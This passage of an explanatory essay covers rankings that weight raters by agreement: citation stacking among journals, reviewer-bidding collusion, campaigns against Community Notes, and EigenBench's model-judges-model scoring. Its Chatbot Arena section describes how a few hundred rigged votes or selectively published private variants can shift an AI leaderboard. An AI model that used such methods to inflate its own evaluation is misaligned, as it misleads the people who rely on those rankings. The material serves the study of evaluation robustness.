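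The citations also went mostly to papers from 2006 and 2007, the two years that counted toward the score. Those papers received 71.5% of the 2008 citations to work IJNSNS had published since 2000, compared with 16% and 8% for the two respected journals. When Arnold and Fowler used papers from 2000 to 2005 instead, IJNSNS's score fell to 1.27, while the third-place journal's rose from 2.80 to 10.4. An expert review for the Australian Research Council put IJNSNS in the third of four quality tiers, which implies a rank between 75th and 150th.

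Without self-citations, IJNSNS's impact factor would still have been about 8.3, more than double the runner-up's, but it would have been below 2.7 without any of the citations connected to its editors.

Heneberg (2016), in *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking*, found a similar pattern in three Romanian physics journals with the same publisher. In the year after publication, more than half of the citations to each journal's papers came from within the group. By the fourth year, this share fell to between 8% and 24%. One journal's impact factor rose from 0.088 in 2009 to 1.658 in 2014, and even without self-citations it would have reached 1.429.

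### Plain counts and eigenvector scores under stacking

Bibliometricians call it citation stacking when journals cite each other excessively. Arnold and Fowler didn't calculate an eigenvector score for IJNSNS, but a simple example shows how stacking affects the two kinds of ranking.

Suppose that ordinary journals each give and receive 1,000 citations a year. Two weak journals also give 1,000 each, but receive only 100 each, all from ordinary journals. They then start sending a share $q$ of their references to each other. Each journal's plain count rises from 100 to $100 + 1000q$. Write $h$ for the score each gets from restarts and from other journals. Its eigenvector score $x$ then satisfies

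$$x = h + (1-\alpha)\,q\,x, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{h}{1-(1-\alpha)q}.$$

The table shows how many times higher each score becomes.

| References sent to partner | Plain count | Eigenvector, no restart | Eigenvector, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 20 | 6.9 |

Moderate citation stacking helps much less under an eigenvector ranking because a weak partner has little score to pass on. Without restarts, extreme stacking helps more, as the two-group formula predicts for a group that passes almost none of its score to outsiders.

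Suppose a journal with ten times the average score joins a citation ring and sends 50 of its 1,000 yearly references to one of the ring's weak journals. The weak journal's plain citation count rises by half, but its eigenvector score, computed without restarts, becomes six times as high. Eigenvector weighting therefore gives a ring a reason to recruit an editor at a respected journal.

For most journals, the choice of ranking makes little difference. *Eigenfactor* (2008) reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between Eigenfactor scores and plain citation totals for medical journals. González-Pereira and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.92 between SJR and a plain three-year citation average. Where the two differed, SJR tended to give lower ranks to journals that got many citations from less important ones. Citation stacking by weak journals would produce this pattern, but so would honest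 citations from a minor field.

### Finding and suspending citation rings

Clarivate publishes impact factors in its Journal Citation Reports and suspends journals when self-citation or citation stacking distorts their rank. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) reported that Clarivate suspended 20 journals that year, 14 for self-citation and six for stacking, and that suspensions last one year.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2016) described a typical case of citation stacking, in which one medical informatics journal supplied 39% of another's citations in 2015. Both journals had the same publisher, and 86% of those citations were to papers from the two years that counted toward the ranking. Thomson Reuters suspended the journal that gave the citations. The company avoided the term "citation cartel" because the pattern doesn't show whether anyone meant to manipulate the ranking.

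These checks look at pairs of journals. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) introduces CIDRE, a method for finding larger groups. It has to avoid the mistake EigenTrust made with Wayne's university, since journals in the same field naturally cite one another. CIDRE first sorts journals into fields by their citation patterns, then estimates how many citations to expect between each pair. If the journals in a field exchange 100,000 citations among themselves, and one journal gives 1% of them while another receives 0.5%, the expected number from the first to the second is 5.

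CIDRE keeps a link between two journals only if it carries significantly more citations than expected and most of those citations are to papers from the previous two years. It then removes any journal that neither gives nor receives at least 15% of its citations through such links within the group, repeating this until no more journals drop out. It flags each remaining connected group that contains more than 50 citations.

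Kojaku and colleagues applied CIDRE to 48,821 journals and found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019, averaging four journals each. These included 12 of the 22 groups that Journal Citation Reports had suspended, and CIDRE found ten of them before the suspension. Three standard methods for finding clusters in networks matched none of the 22. CIDRE missed some groups because its database lacked retracted papers. When the researchers restored two of these papers, CIDRE found the group they belonged to.

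Some of the other groups have plausible innocent explanations. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* published an annual bibliography in which 40 of the 42 pages were references. It supplied more than half of the impact factor of each of seven literature journals. Two crystallography journals told authors to cite a paper about commonly used software, which raised the impact factor of the journal that had published the paper.

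A surgery case is harder to judge. Two journals required authors to cite a set of reporting guidelines published in a third journal, and those citations accounted for 20% of the third journal's impact factor. The guidelines may well have been useful, but their author was an executive editor of both the third journal and one of the journals that required the citation. Kojaku and colleagues therefore advise using CIDRE to help experts investigate, not to decide cases automatically.

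Suspension seems to discourage stacking. CIDRE flagged seven of the suspended groups in several years before their suspension, but none more than a year afterward. But a penalty based on citation patterns can be unfair to small fields, whose journals have few others to cite. The Scholarly Kitchen raised this concern after Clarivate suspended three economic history journals in 2018.

A small amount of citation trading has the most effect in fields where citations are scarce. In 2023, Clarivate left mathematics out of its annual list of highly cited researchers. It said that mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so small increases can distort the results and make the field more vulnerable to manipulation.

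### Bidding for a partner's paper

Conferences usually give no extra weight to reviewers whose own papers score well. But each paper gets only a few reviews, often three, so one dishonest reviewer can control a third of its score. The hard part for a ring is getting its members assigned to one another's papers.

Large conferences make these assignments by computer. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received more than 21,000 submissions in its latest cycle. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to review, and software estimates how well each reviewer's past work matches each paper. An optimiser then looks for the assignment with the highest total match, while limiting each reviewer's workload and avoiding declared conflicts of interest. Reviewers give up nothing by bidding, and the organisers can't check whether their interest is genuine.

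In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Littman publicly described rings of researchers who already knew one another and exploited this process. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) found that strangers now recruit each other openly in WhatsApp groups, Telegram channels and posts on X. They exchange the identifiers of their submissions, bid on each other's papers and promise high scores. Because they have never worked together, they have no conflict of interest to declare. Stopping reviewers from affecting their own papers' results would not help either, because each colluder reviews only the partner's paper.

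No conference releases its bidding data, so Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 submissions and 9,000 reviewers. Bidding on a partner's paper raised a colluder's chance of being assigned it from 0.3% to 31%. The chance rose to 86% if the colluder also tailored a publication list or a submission's text to improve the software's match between reviewer and paper.

They then tested four kinds of detector on simulated conferences where 5% of reviewers were colluding. They set each detector to flag 5% of honest reviewers by mistake and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of colluders caught with the share of flagged reviewers who are colluders. At these settings, flagging reviewers at random would score about 0.05, and a detector that caught every colluder would score only 0.68.

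| Bidding strategy | Best F1 score of any detector | Chance of getting the paper | Same, with direct swaps forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid only on partners' papers | 0.156 | 31.2% | 25.7% |
| Hide these bids among genuine ones | 0.322 | 27.1% | 22.6% |
| Form a ring of three or more | 0.110 | 25.5% | 24.9% |
| Combine these with a tailored match | 0.216 | 67.3% | 66.5% |

A detector that looks for reviewers who bid on each other's papers got the highest score, 0.322, which corresponds to catching about 37% of colluders, with nearly three quarters of the flagged reviewers innocent. Hiding the bids made this detector work better, because reviewers who bid widely are more likely to have a mutual bid with an honest author by accident. Adding a third member to the ring reduced the detector's score to 0.032, worse than chance.

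The last column shows the effect of a rule against assigning two reviewers to each other's papers. The rule did not reduce match quality for honest reviewers, but it prevented only about a fifth of the assignments that simple pairs wanted. When a bid succeeds 31% of the time, both partners get their assignments only about 10% of the time if the two outcomes are independent. Usually, when a pair succeeds, only one partner gets the other's paper. The rule allows this, and the other partner can return the favour at a later conference.

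### Why strangers keep their promises

Once a colluder is assigned the partner's paper, writing the promised review takes effort and carries some risk. It doesn't change the review the colluder's own paper gets, which depends on the partner. So in a single round, each does better by reviewing honestly. If both expect this, neither will bother to bid on the other's paper.

Xing and Brian argue that repetition keeps the arrangement alive. Authors see their own reviews, so they know when a partner has broken a promise. Conferences recur every few months, and the recruitment group can shun anyone who cheats. Let $b$ be the value of a favourable review, $e$ the extra effort of writing one, $f$ the expected penalty and $r$ the cost of using up a bid. If a bid succeeds with probability $\rho$, each round brings a colluder $\rho b$ on average and costs $\rho(e+f)+r$. A colluder who cheats saves this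 round's cost but loses all future favours. Let $v$ be the weight the colluder gives to the next round compared with this one, allowing for the chance that the partnership ends. Keeping the promise pays if

$$v \ge \frac{e+f}{b} + \frac{r}{\rho b}.$$

A dishonest favourable review has to survive discussion with reviewers who have read the paper honestly, so a convincing one can take hours to write. A language model cuts this to minutes. In the simulation, Xing and Brian set the effort at 40% of the review's value for a handwritten review and 8% for one written with a language model. This lowers the threshold for $v$ by 0.32, whatever the other costs are. The share of the simulated population able to sustain collusion rose from 68% to 92%.

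The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size depends on effort levels that Xing and Brian assumed. Colluding authors can also write the review themselves and send it to their partner, who then spends almost no time on it. In the simulation, this raised the share only slightly further, to 95%. Software that detects machine-written text wouldn't catch such a review, since a person wrote it.

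### Randomising the assignment

Steven Jecmen and colleagues proposed a different defence in 2020. The organisers set a limit on the probability that any reviewer gets any given paper, then assign papers at random within that limit. If the limit is 50% and each paper needs three reviews, at least six reviewers must have some chance of getting each paper. A colluder who looks like the perfect match still misses the paper at least half the time. According to Xing and Brian, Jecmen and colleagues measured a 5–15% loss in match quality.

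In Xing and Brian's simulation, randomisation reduced the success rate of the combined strategy from 67% to 31%, while honest reviewers kept 96.8% of their match quality. Forbidding direct swaps as well reduced the success rate only slightly further, to 30.8%.

Randomisation also makes it harder for colluding strangers to police each other. Bids are private, so a colluder who doesn't get the partner's paper may have been unlucky or may never have bid. Suppose partners want at most a 10% chance of dropping someone loyal by mistake. When bids succeed 67% of the time, they can drop a partner after three misses in a row, but at 31% they have to wait for seven. Xing and Brian calculate that any limit above five misses is too lenient to stop a partner from quietly giving up on bidding, so at 31% the partners can't enforce their agreement.

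That margin is narrow and depends on values that no conference publishes. Partners might also get around the problem by sending each other screenshots of their bids, though they could change the bids afterwards. Colleagues who already trust one another, like those in Littman's account, have less need to check, so randomisation affects them mainly by lowering the chance of assignment.

Organisers would struggle to tell from overall results whether collusion was working. A simple colluding pair raised its papers' chance of acceptance only from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers used the combined strategy, they displaced 70 papers by honest authors, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations. The displaced papers and their replacements were all close to the borderline.

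The defences in the two settings act at different points, and the evidence for them varies.

| Defence | Where it acts | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring self-citations | Aggregation | Would cut IJNSNS's impact factor from 8.9 to about 8.3 |
| Weighting by the citing journal's score | Aggregation | Rank correlations of 0.92–0.95 with plain counts, but no test against a known ring |
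| Suspending journals | Aggregation | CIDRE flagged none of the suspended groups once a year had passed |
| Forbidding direct swaps | Who rates whom | Simple pairs' success fell from 31% to 26% in simulation |
| Randomised assignment | Who rates whom | Combined strategy's success fell from 67% to 31% in simulation |

Randomised assignment had the largest measured effect on a ring's chances, though only in simulation, and it worked without identifying any colluders. It requires an operator who decides who judges whom. Clarivate doesn't control who cites whom, so it must look for rings after they have formed and distinguish them from bibliographies, software papers and small fields.

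## Crowd raters weighted by agreement

Community Notes, which X (formerly Twitter) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. Unlike reviewers assigned by conference organisers, these volunteers choose what to rate. To limit the influence of careless or dishonest raters, the algorithm leaves out ratings from people whose past ratings often disagreed with its decisions.

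### How X scores a note

Birdwatch's first rule showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so one political camp could get a note shown by turning up in large numbers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It scores a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

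$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the rater's own leniency. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ have the same sign when the rater and the note lean the same way. The last term, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint can't explain, and X shows the note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40. Nobody tells the algorithm anyone's politics. It infers the viewpoints from the ratings by choosing all the values together to minimise

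$$\sum_{u,n}\left[(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2+i_u^2+i_n^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)\right].$$

The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint wherever it can.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose ten raters of average leniency rate a note, $\mu$ is 0.17, and raters from the two camps have viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5. If the raters' values stay fixed, the formula gives these scores:

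| Ratings | Share "helpful" | $i_n$ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from each camp, all helpful | 100% | 0.72 | Yes |
| Five from each camp, four of each helpful | 80% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Ten from one camp, all helpful | 100% | 0.35 | No |
| Nine from one camp helpful, one from the other not | 90% | 0.32 | No |

The old 84% rule would have shown the last two notes and rejected the second.

Wojcik and colleagues tested both rules in a survey in December 2021. People who saw a note picked by the new algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes picked by the old rule. They also used this survey to choose the algorithm, so the 41% figure may be too high. In a second survey, which included notes scoring somewhat below the threshold, the reduction was 26%.

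### Which raters count

After the first fit, the algorithm provisionally labels each note "helpful" at 0.40 or above, "not helpful" at −0.08 or below, and "needs more ratings" in between. It then calculates each rater's helpfulness score, the share of their ratings that matched these labels. The algorithm drops raters who score below 66% and fits the model again. In 2022, this filter and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed about half of all raters and ratings.

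A rating counts towards a rater's score only if the rater made it before the note got its label and within 48 hours of the note's creation. X publishes the ratings after 48 hours, so a later rater could copy them. Ratings of notes that still need more ratings don't count. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater also gets a penalty worth ten matches for rating a note as helpful when other raters strongly agree that it is abusive.

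Unlike in the eigenvector ranking $t = tT$, raters judge notes instead of each other, so a rater needs no endorsements, only a record of matching the labels. The weight is also all or nothing, so someone who matches 67% of labels counts as much as someone who matches 99%. The algorithm corrects the weights once, while power iteration repeats until the scores settle. An eigenvector ranking also has no viewpoint term, so it can't discount praise from only one camp.

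Both methods contain a loop in which ratings determine the labels, the labels determine whose ratings count, and those ratings determine the final labels. Like an eigenvector ranking without trusted seeds, Community Notes has no outside judgement in the loop that could show when most raters are wrong. Raters who want to keep voting also have a reason to predict the label instead of giving their honest opinion. The 48-hour rule prevents them from copying the label, but they can still guess it.

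Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose making the weights continuous by multiplying the helpfulness term by a sensitivity $\rho_u$ for each rater. This sensitivity is high if the rater's scores follow notes' estimated quality after adjusting for viewpoint and leniency. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on high-traffic notes. It also reduced the effect of simulated attacks.

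The estimates of quality and sensitivity depend on each other, which makes the method more like $t = tT$. It could therefore have the same weakness that spies exploited in EigenTrust. A patient group could earn a high $\rho_u$ by rating most notes honestly, then use it to sway the few notes it cares about.

### Campaigns against helpful notes

A dishonest minority can make the filter fail. In the simplified case, a note rated by equal numbers from both camps needs about 63% "helpful" ratings to reach 0.40. If 70% of honest raters find it helpful, it falls below the threshold once dishonest raters from both camps make up more than 10% of the total and all reject it. The note then goes back to "needs more ratings", so those rejections never count against the dishonest raters.

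*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) measured the effect by running X's open-source code on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness was known. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In a simulation of 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings as sparse as on X, it missed 30–40% of helpful notes under favourable conditions and more than 80% when honest raters varied widely in leniency.

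Truong and colleagues then added raters who voted against any note they thought helpful. The filter removed most of them as long as they made up less than 10% of raters. At about 12%, the filter stopped working, and every note the algorithm published was unhelpful. Without coordinating, the dishonest raters had changed enough labels that their own ratings no longer looked inaccurate.

A group that targeted only notes leaning one way had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress them. The algorithm then published 1% of the targeted notes, down from around 20%, while other notes were almost unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, a group with as few as 5% of raters could suppress nearly all the helpful notes it targeted.

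The June 2025 data covered 1.15 million raters on X, so 12% would be about 138,000 people. But the simulation spread dishonest raters evenly over the notes, while a real campaign can send its members to a single note.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes one such campaign. A note correcting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy reached "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it. The person who had posted the false claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and it lost its status about a day later. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute, found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though notes can also lose their status without a campaign, when publication brings in new raters.

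### Fabricated agreement and X's safeguards

A group can also try to get a poor note shown. The viewpoint term makes this harder, because the group's accounts must appear to disagree with one another on other notes. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by Stanford researchers and X staff, calculates how many extra ratings this would take, using real notes from January 2025 that were less than two weeks old.

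| Notes with a starting score below | Share that fewer than 10 extra ratings could lift over 0.40 |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | Up to 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | Up to 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes not yet shown) | Up to 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten such ratings would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers, because X requires each rater to verify one. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. When the raters' values are fixed, fitting a note amounts to drawing a line through its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis and $i_n$ as the line's height at zero. If all the ratings come from one side, a low rating from the far end of that side can tilt the line so that it is higher at zero.

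These results apply to the core model alone. X already had other safeguards:

- X looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar ratings, and can drop those ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.
- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.

In response to the study, X added another check, which asks a sample of contributors to rate each note and calculates a second score from their ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note. Like randomised assignment at conferences, this works without identifying the colluders. Using a cost model rather than attacks on the live system, Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts if X sampled 1% of contributors.

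Most of these safeguards stop a note from appearing, which protects X from showing a bad note but doesn't help a good note that members of a Telegram channel have voted down. Of the four, only the search for similar ratings could restore such a note, by dropping the hostile votes.

### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only humans rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September. Under the rules described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), each AI writer first submits 50 test notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes.

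After that, an AI writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by its total number of notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Raters' agreement therefore determines how much each AI writer can publish as well as which notes appear.

AI's share of helpful notes grew quickly. Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* put it at about 23% in early February 2026. By June, according to Miller and colleagues, X's own Community Writer produced 52% of helpful notes, while accounting for 41% of proposed notes and 22% of ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. By September, X was showing 86% more helpful notes a day than before it admitted AI writers.

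*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) field-tested an independent AI note writer. Raters approved 13% of its notes and 18% of human notes, but rejected 1% of its notes and 4% of human ones. The AI notes are hard to compare with the human ones because they appeared later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score.

All of these results measure raters' approval, which X's writer also learns to predict. One of its models was trained on notes that raters found helpful, and another rejects drafts they would probably dislike. This should make the notes clearer and more neutral, but it also rewards a false note that people on both sides find convincing.

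The AI writer also deletes notes that it expects to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a few hostile early raters might be able to get a good note deleted before others see it. Because the same algorithm scores human and AI notes, ratings of this one program's notes now help decide whose votes count.

### Equal votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, gives its voters equal weight. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then calculates each model's score from all the votes. Agreeing with others doesn't give a voter more weight, so a dishonest group can't increase the weight of its votes, but careful voters also get no more weight than careless ones.

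Three teams showed how few votes it takes to change the ranking. Wenting Zhao and colleagues estimated that if 10% of votes were careless or dishonest, some models would move by up to five places. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found in an offline simulation that about a thousand votes could promote or demote a chosen model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reduced this number to hundreds, in simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes. A small number of votes is enough partly because many models have nearly equal scores. The site also fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third.

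The Arena already limited how often people could vote, blocked bots and looked for suspicious voters. Huang and colleagues worked with its developers on further defences, including logins and tests to tell people from software. Like X's phone checks, these make each dishonest vote harder to cast.

Companies can also improve a model's rank without any dishonest votes. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants can publish the best result and withhold the rest. If 27 variants are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper.

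The version a company tests may also differ from the one it releases. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation entered the ranking in second place, while the publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules. Weighting voters by agreement would not have helped in either case, because the votes were honest.

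Agreement weighting could help the Arena resist dishonest votes if it kept a record of each voter. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the filter caught most dishonest raters when there were few of them, whereas equal weighting lets every bad vote distort the result a little. But a slightly larger group of dishonest raters disabled the filter completely, and an operator who sees only the ratings may not know how close a system is to that point. The filter also makes it harder to correct errors that most raters share, because it removes people who were right when the majority was wrong.

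## EigenBench: language models scoring each other's values

EigenBench uses language models as judges, whereas Community Notes and Chatbot Arena use people. The models judge how well one another's answers fit a stated set of values, such as kindness, and each model's vote counts in proportion to its own score.

### Eigenmorality

The idea comes from *Eigenmorality*, a 2014 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson began with a circular definition of moral people as those who cooperate with other moral people and refuse to cooperate with immoral ones. An eigenvector can resolve the circularity, as it does when ranking web pages. People gain moral credit by cooperating with others, and they gain more if those others have a lot of credit.

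Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark tried two versions of the score on a tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which programs meet repeatedly and choose each time whether to cooperate or betray. "Eigenjesus" never penalises cooperation, so the program that always cooperated came first. "Eigenmoses" also rewards players for betraying bad ones. The program that always cooperated fell below the median under Eigenmoses, and a program that retaliates only after two betrayals in a row came first. The program that always betrayed came last under both versions.

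Both versions go wrong when the majority behaves badly. In Aaronson's example, 98% of players are nice to each other and cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature. The 2% are nice to each other and cruel in return. Both scores rate the 98% as almost perfectly good and the 2% as almost perfectly evil. One commenter asked whether the method would simply find the largest group of people who believe each other. Another, Luca Trevisan, pointed out that it can't tell a crime syndicate that everyone hates from an equally large ethnic minority that everyone hates. Aaronson suggested considering who betrayed whom first, but a table of mutual approval doesn't contain that information.

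The trust matrix makes each rater's trust sum to 1, but this helps only if the two groups ignore each other completely. In that case no score passes between them, and power iteration from equal scores leaves all 100 players equal. If each player instead trusts each outsider 1% as much as each member of their own group, themselves included, the minority gives a third of its trust to the majority, because the majority is so large, and gets almost none of the majority's trust in return. Each majority member then ends up with 33 times the score of each minority member.

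A commenter called Rahul argued that people link to web pages for their own reasons, so links carry real information even when some people are gaming the ranking. But if trust ratings exist only to decide an outcome, people can choose the outcome first and then pick ratings to suit it. Aaronson agreed and had no good answer. EigenBench's judgements, unlike citations or downloads, also exist only to produce the ranking.

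### From blind comparisons to scores

Chang and colleagues credit Aaronson's post as their inspiration. EigenBench needs a group of models, a set of scenarios and a written list of criteria called a "constitution". The constitution for Universal Kindness has eight criteria, one of which favours the response that "seems motivated by actual caring rather than performative concern". Chang and colleagues also wrote constitutions for conservatism and deep ecology. Most of their scenarios are questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit.

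For each comparison, two models answer a scenario and another model judges. The judge writes a separate reflection on each answer, then decides which answer fits the criteria better or declares a tie. Each judge sees the answers in both orders, and if its preference flips with the order, EigenBench records a tie. The separate reflections reduce order bias but don't remove it. GPT 4.1 Nano, for example, chose whichever answer came first 42% of the time without the reflections and 24% of the time with them.

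The process is blind on both sides. The models that answer never see the constitution, and the judges don't know who wrote the answers.

The next step turns the comparisons into numbers with the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, a standard way to estimate strengths from wins, losses and ties. If $s_{ij}$ is the strength of model $j$ in the eyes of judge $i$, the probability that the judge prefers $j$ to $k$ is

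$$P_i(j \succ k) = \frac{s_{ij}}{s_{ij}+s_{ik}+\lambda_i\sqrt{s_{ij}s_{ik}}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the judge's tendency to declare ties. With strengths of 4 and 1 and $\lambda_i$ = 1, the judge prefers the stronger model 57% of the time, prefers the weaker one 14% of the time and declares a tie 29% of the time.

The strengths have the form $s_{ij} = \exp(u_i \cdot v_j)$, where $v_j$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing model $j$'s disposition and $u_i$ describes how heavily judge $i$ weights each number. If $d$ is 1, all the judges use the same measure of kindness and differ only in how strongly they apply it. If $d$ equals the number of models, each judge can use its own measure. Chang and colleagues choose the $d$ that best predicts held-out comparisons, which is often the largest.

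The trust $T_{ij}$ is the probability that judge $i$ would pick $j$'s answer as the best if it saw everyone's answers to the same scenario. Without ties, this is simply

$$T_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_l s_{il}}.$$

The full formula adds a term for two-way ties. All the entries of $T$ are positive, so $t = tT$ has a single solution even without a restart. EigenBench then converts each score to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, $1500 + 400\log_{10}(Nt_j)$, where $N$ is the number of models. A model with an average score gets 1500, and doubling the score adds about 120 points.

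### Do better-aligned models judge better?

The weighting makes sense only if models that fit the constitution better are also better at judging others by it. In their conference slides, Chang and colleagues call this their "key insight", but they don't test it directly.

Other researchers have found good support for the premise on tasks with right answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared models' accuracy at solving problems with their accuracy at judging solutions, and found correlations of 0.80 on mathematics, 0.71 on general knowledge and 0.90 on programming. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found a positive correlation, but warns that this may only be because stronger models do better at most tasks.

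The evidence is weaker for subjective tasks. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025), 20 models with equal votes ranked each other's advice on conflicts between people. A model's rank as an adviser was only weakly related to its qualities as a judge. Gemini 1.0 Pro came fourth as an adviser, but only 35% of its verdicts stayed the same when the answers were reordered. Mistral Large came 15th but separated the models at least as clearly as any other judge. However, a consistent and decisive judge can still be wrong, so these results are only indirect evidence against the premise.

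*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) comes closest to EigenBench's case because it compares how safely models behave with how well they judge safety. Across three sets of human-labelled judgements, neither a model's own safety nor its general ability consistently predicted its skill as a judge. Judging a value well may take a different skill from acting on it, whereas judging a proof and writing one both require knowing the mathematics.

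### Checks on the rankings

In the main test, eight models from 2025 judged each other in about 30,000 comparisons.

| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 |
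| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 |

The ranking depends heavily on the constitution. Kimi K2 ranked first on deep ecology and last on conservatism, so the judges weren't just scoring the most capable model highest. The scores also differ from the models' self-ratings. Grok 4 had the maximum self-rating for kindness but ranked sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest self-rating and ranked third.

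EigenBench can also detect a deliberate change in a model's character. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving. A version that other researchers had trained on that constitution scored 1573, and the original model scored 1579 with the constitution in its prompt.

Rewording the constitution had little effect on scores. Five versions of the conservatism constitution, each written by a different model, gave scores with a standard deviation of at most 16 points. The choice of scenarios had a larger effect. Grok 4 scored 1468 for kindness on Reddit questions and 1559 on questions that volunteers had put to a chatbot.

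To compare the models with people, Chang and colleagues asked seven human judges, including some of the authors, to make about 400 judgements each. The distance between two judges was the sum of the differences in the shares of trust they gave each model. The average distance between a person and a model was 0.313. Chang and colleagues reported the same average between two people, but their formula, as written, includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those zeros the average between people would be 0.37, so the models were somewhat closer to the people than the people were to one another.

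That is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge with opinions in the middle of a divided group can be close to everyone in it, even if nobody shares those opinions. Seven people, some of them authors, are also too few to represent human views of kindness.

One check uses GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged each other's choices without seeing the answer key. Compared with the models' actual accuracy, the resulting ranking put 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order, which gives a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.77. A random ranking would do this well about once in 200,000 tries. The largest error was for Kimi K2, which was third in accuracy but eighth in the ranking.

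GPQA makes the task easier in one respect, because models that know the correct answer all choose it, while models that are wrong can split among the three other options. Agreement therefore tends to favour accurate models. Judgments of kindness have no answer key, so the better judges don't have this reason to agree.

### What the weighting adds

The paper never compares its eigenvector scores with an equal-weight average of the same judgements, so none of these results show that the weighting helped. The published scores suggest that it made little difference. On kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro's vote counted about twice as much as Llama 4 Maverick's, but compared with equal weights, the weighting shifted only about 10% of the total vote from low-scoring judges to high-scoring ones.

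If the judges that gained weight gave a model five percentage points more of their trust than the judges that lost weight did, the model's share of the total score would rise by half a percentage point, or about 7 Elo points for an average model. In the GPQA test the weights were even closer together, since the top model's vote counted only 1.6 times as much as the bottom model's. An equal-weight average would probably have produced almost the same ranking.

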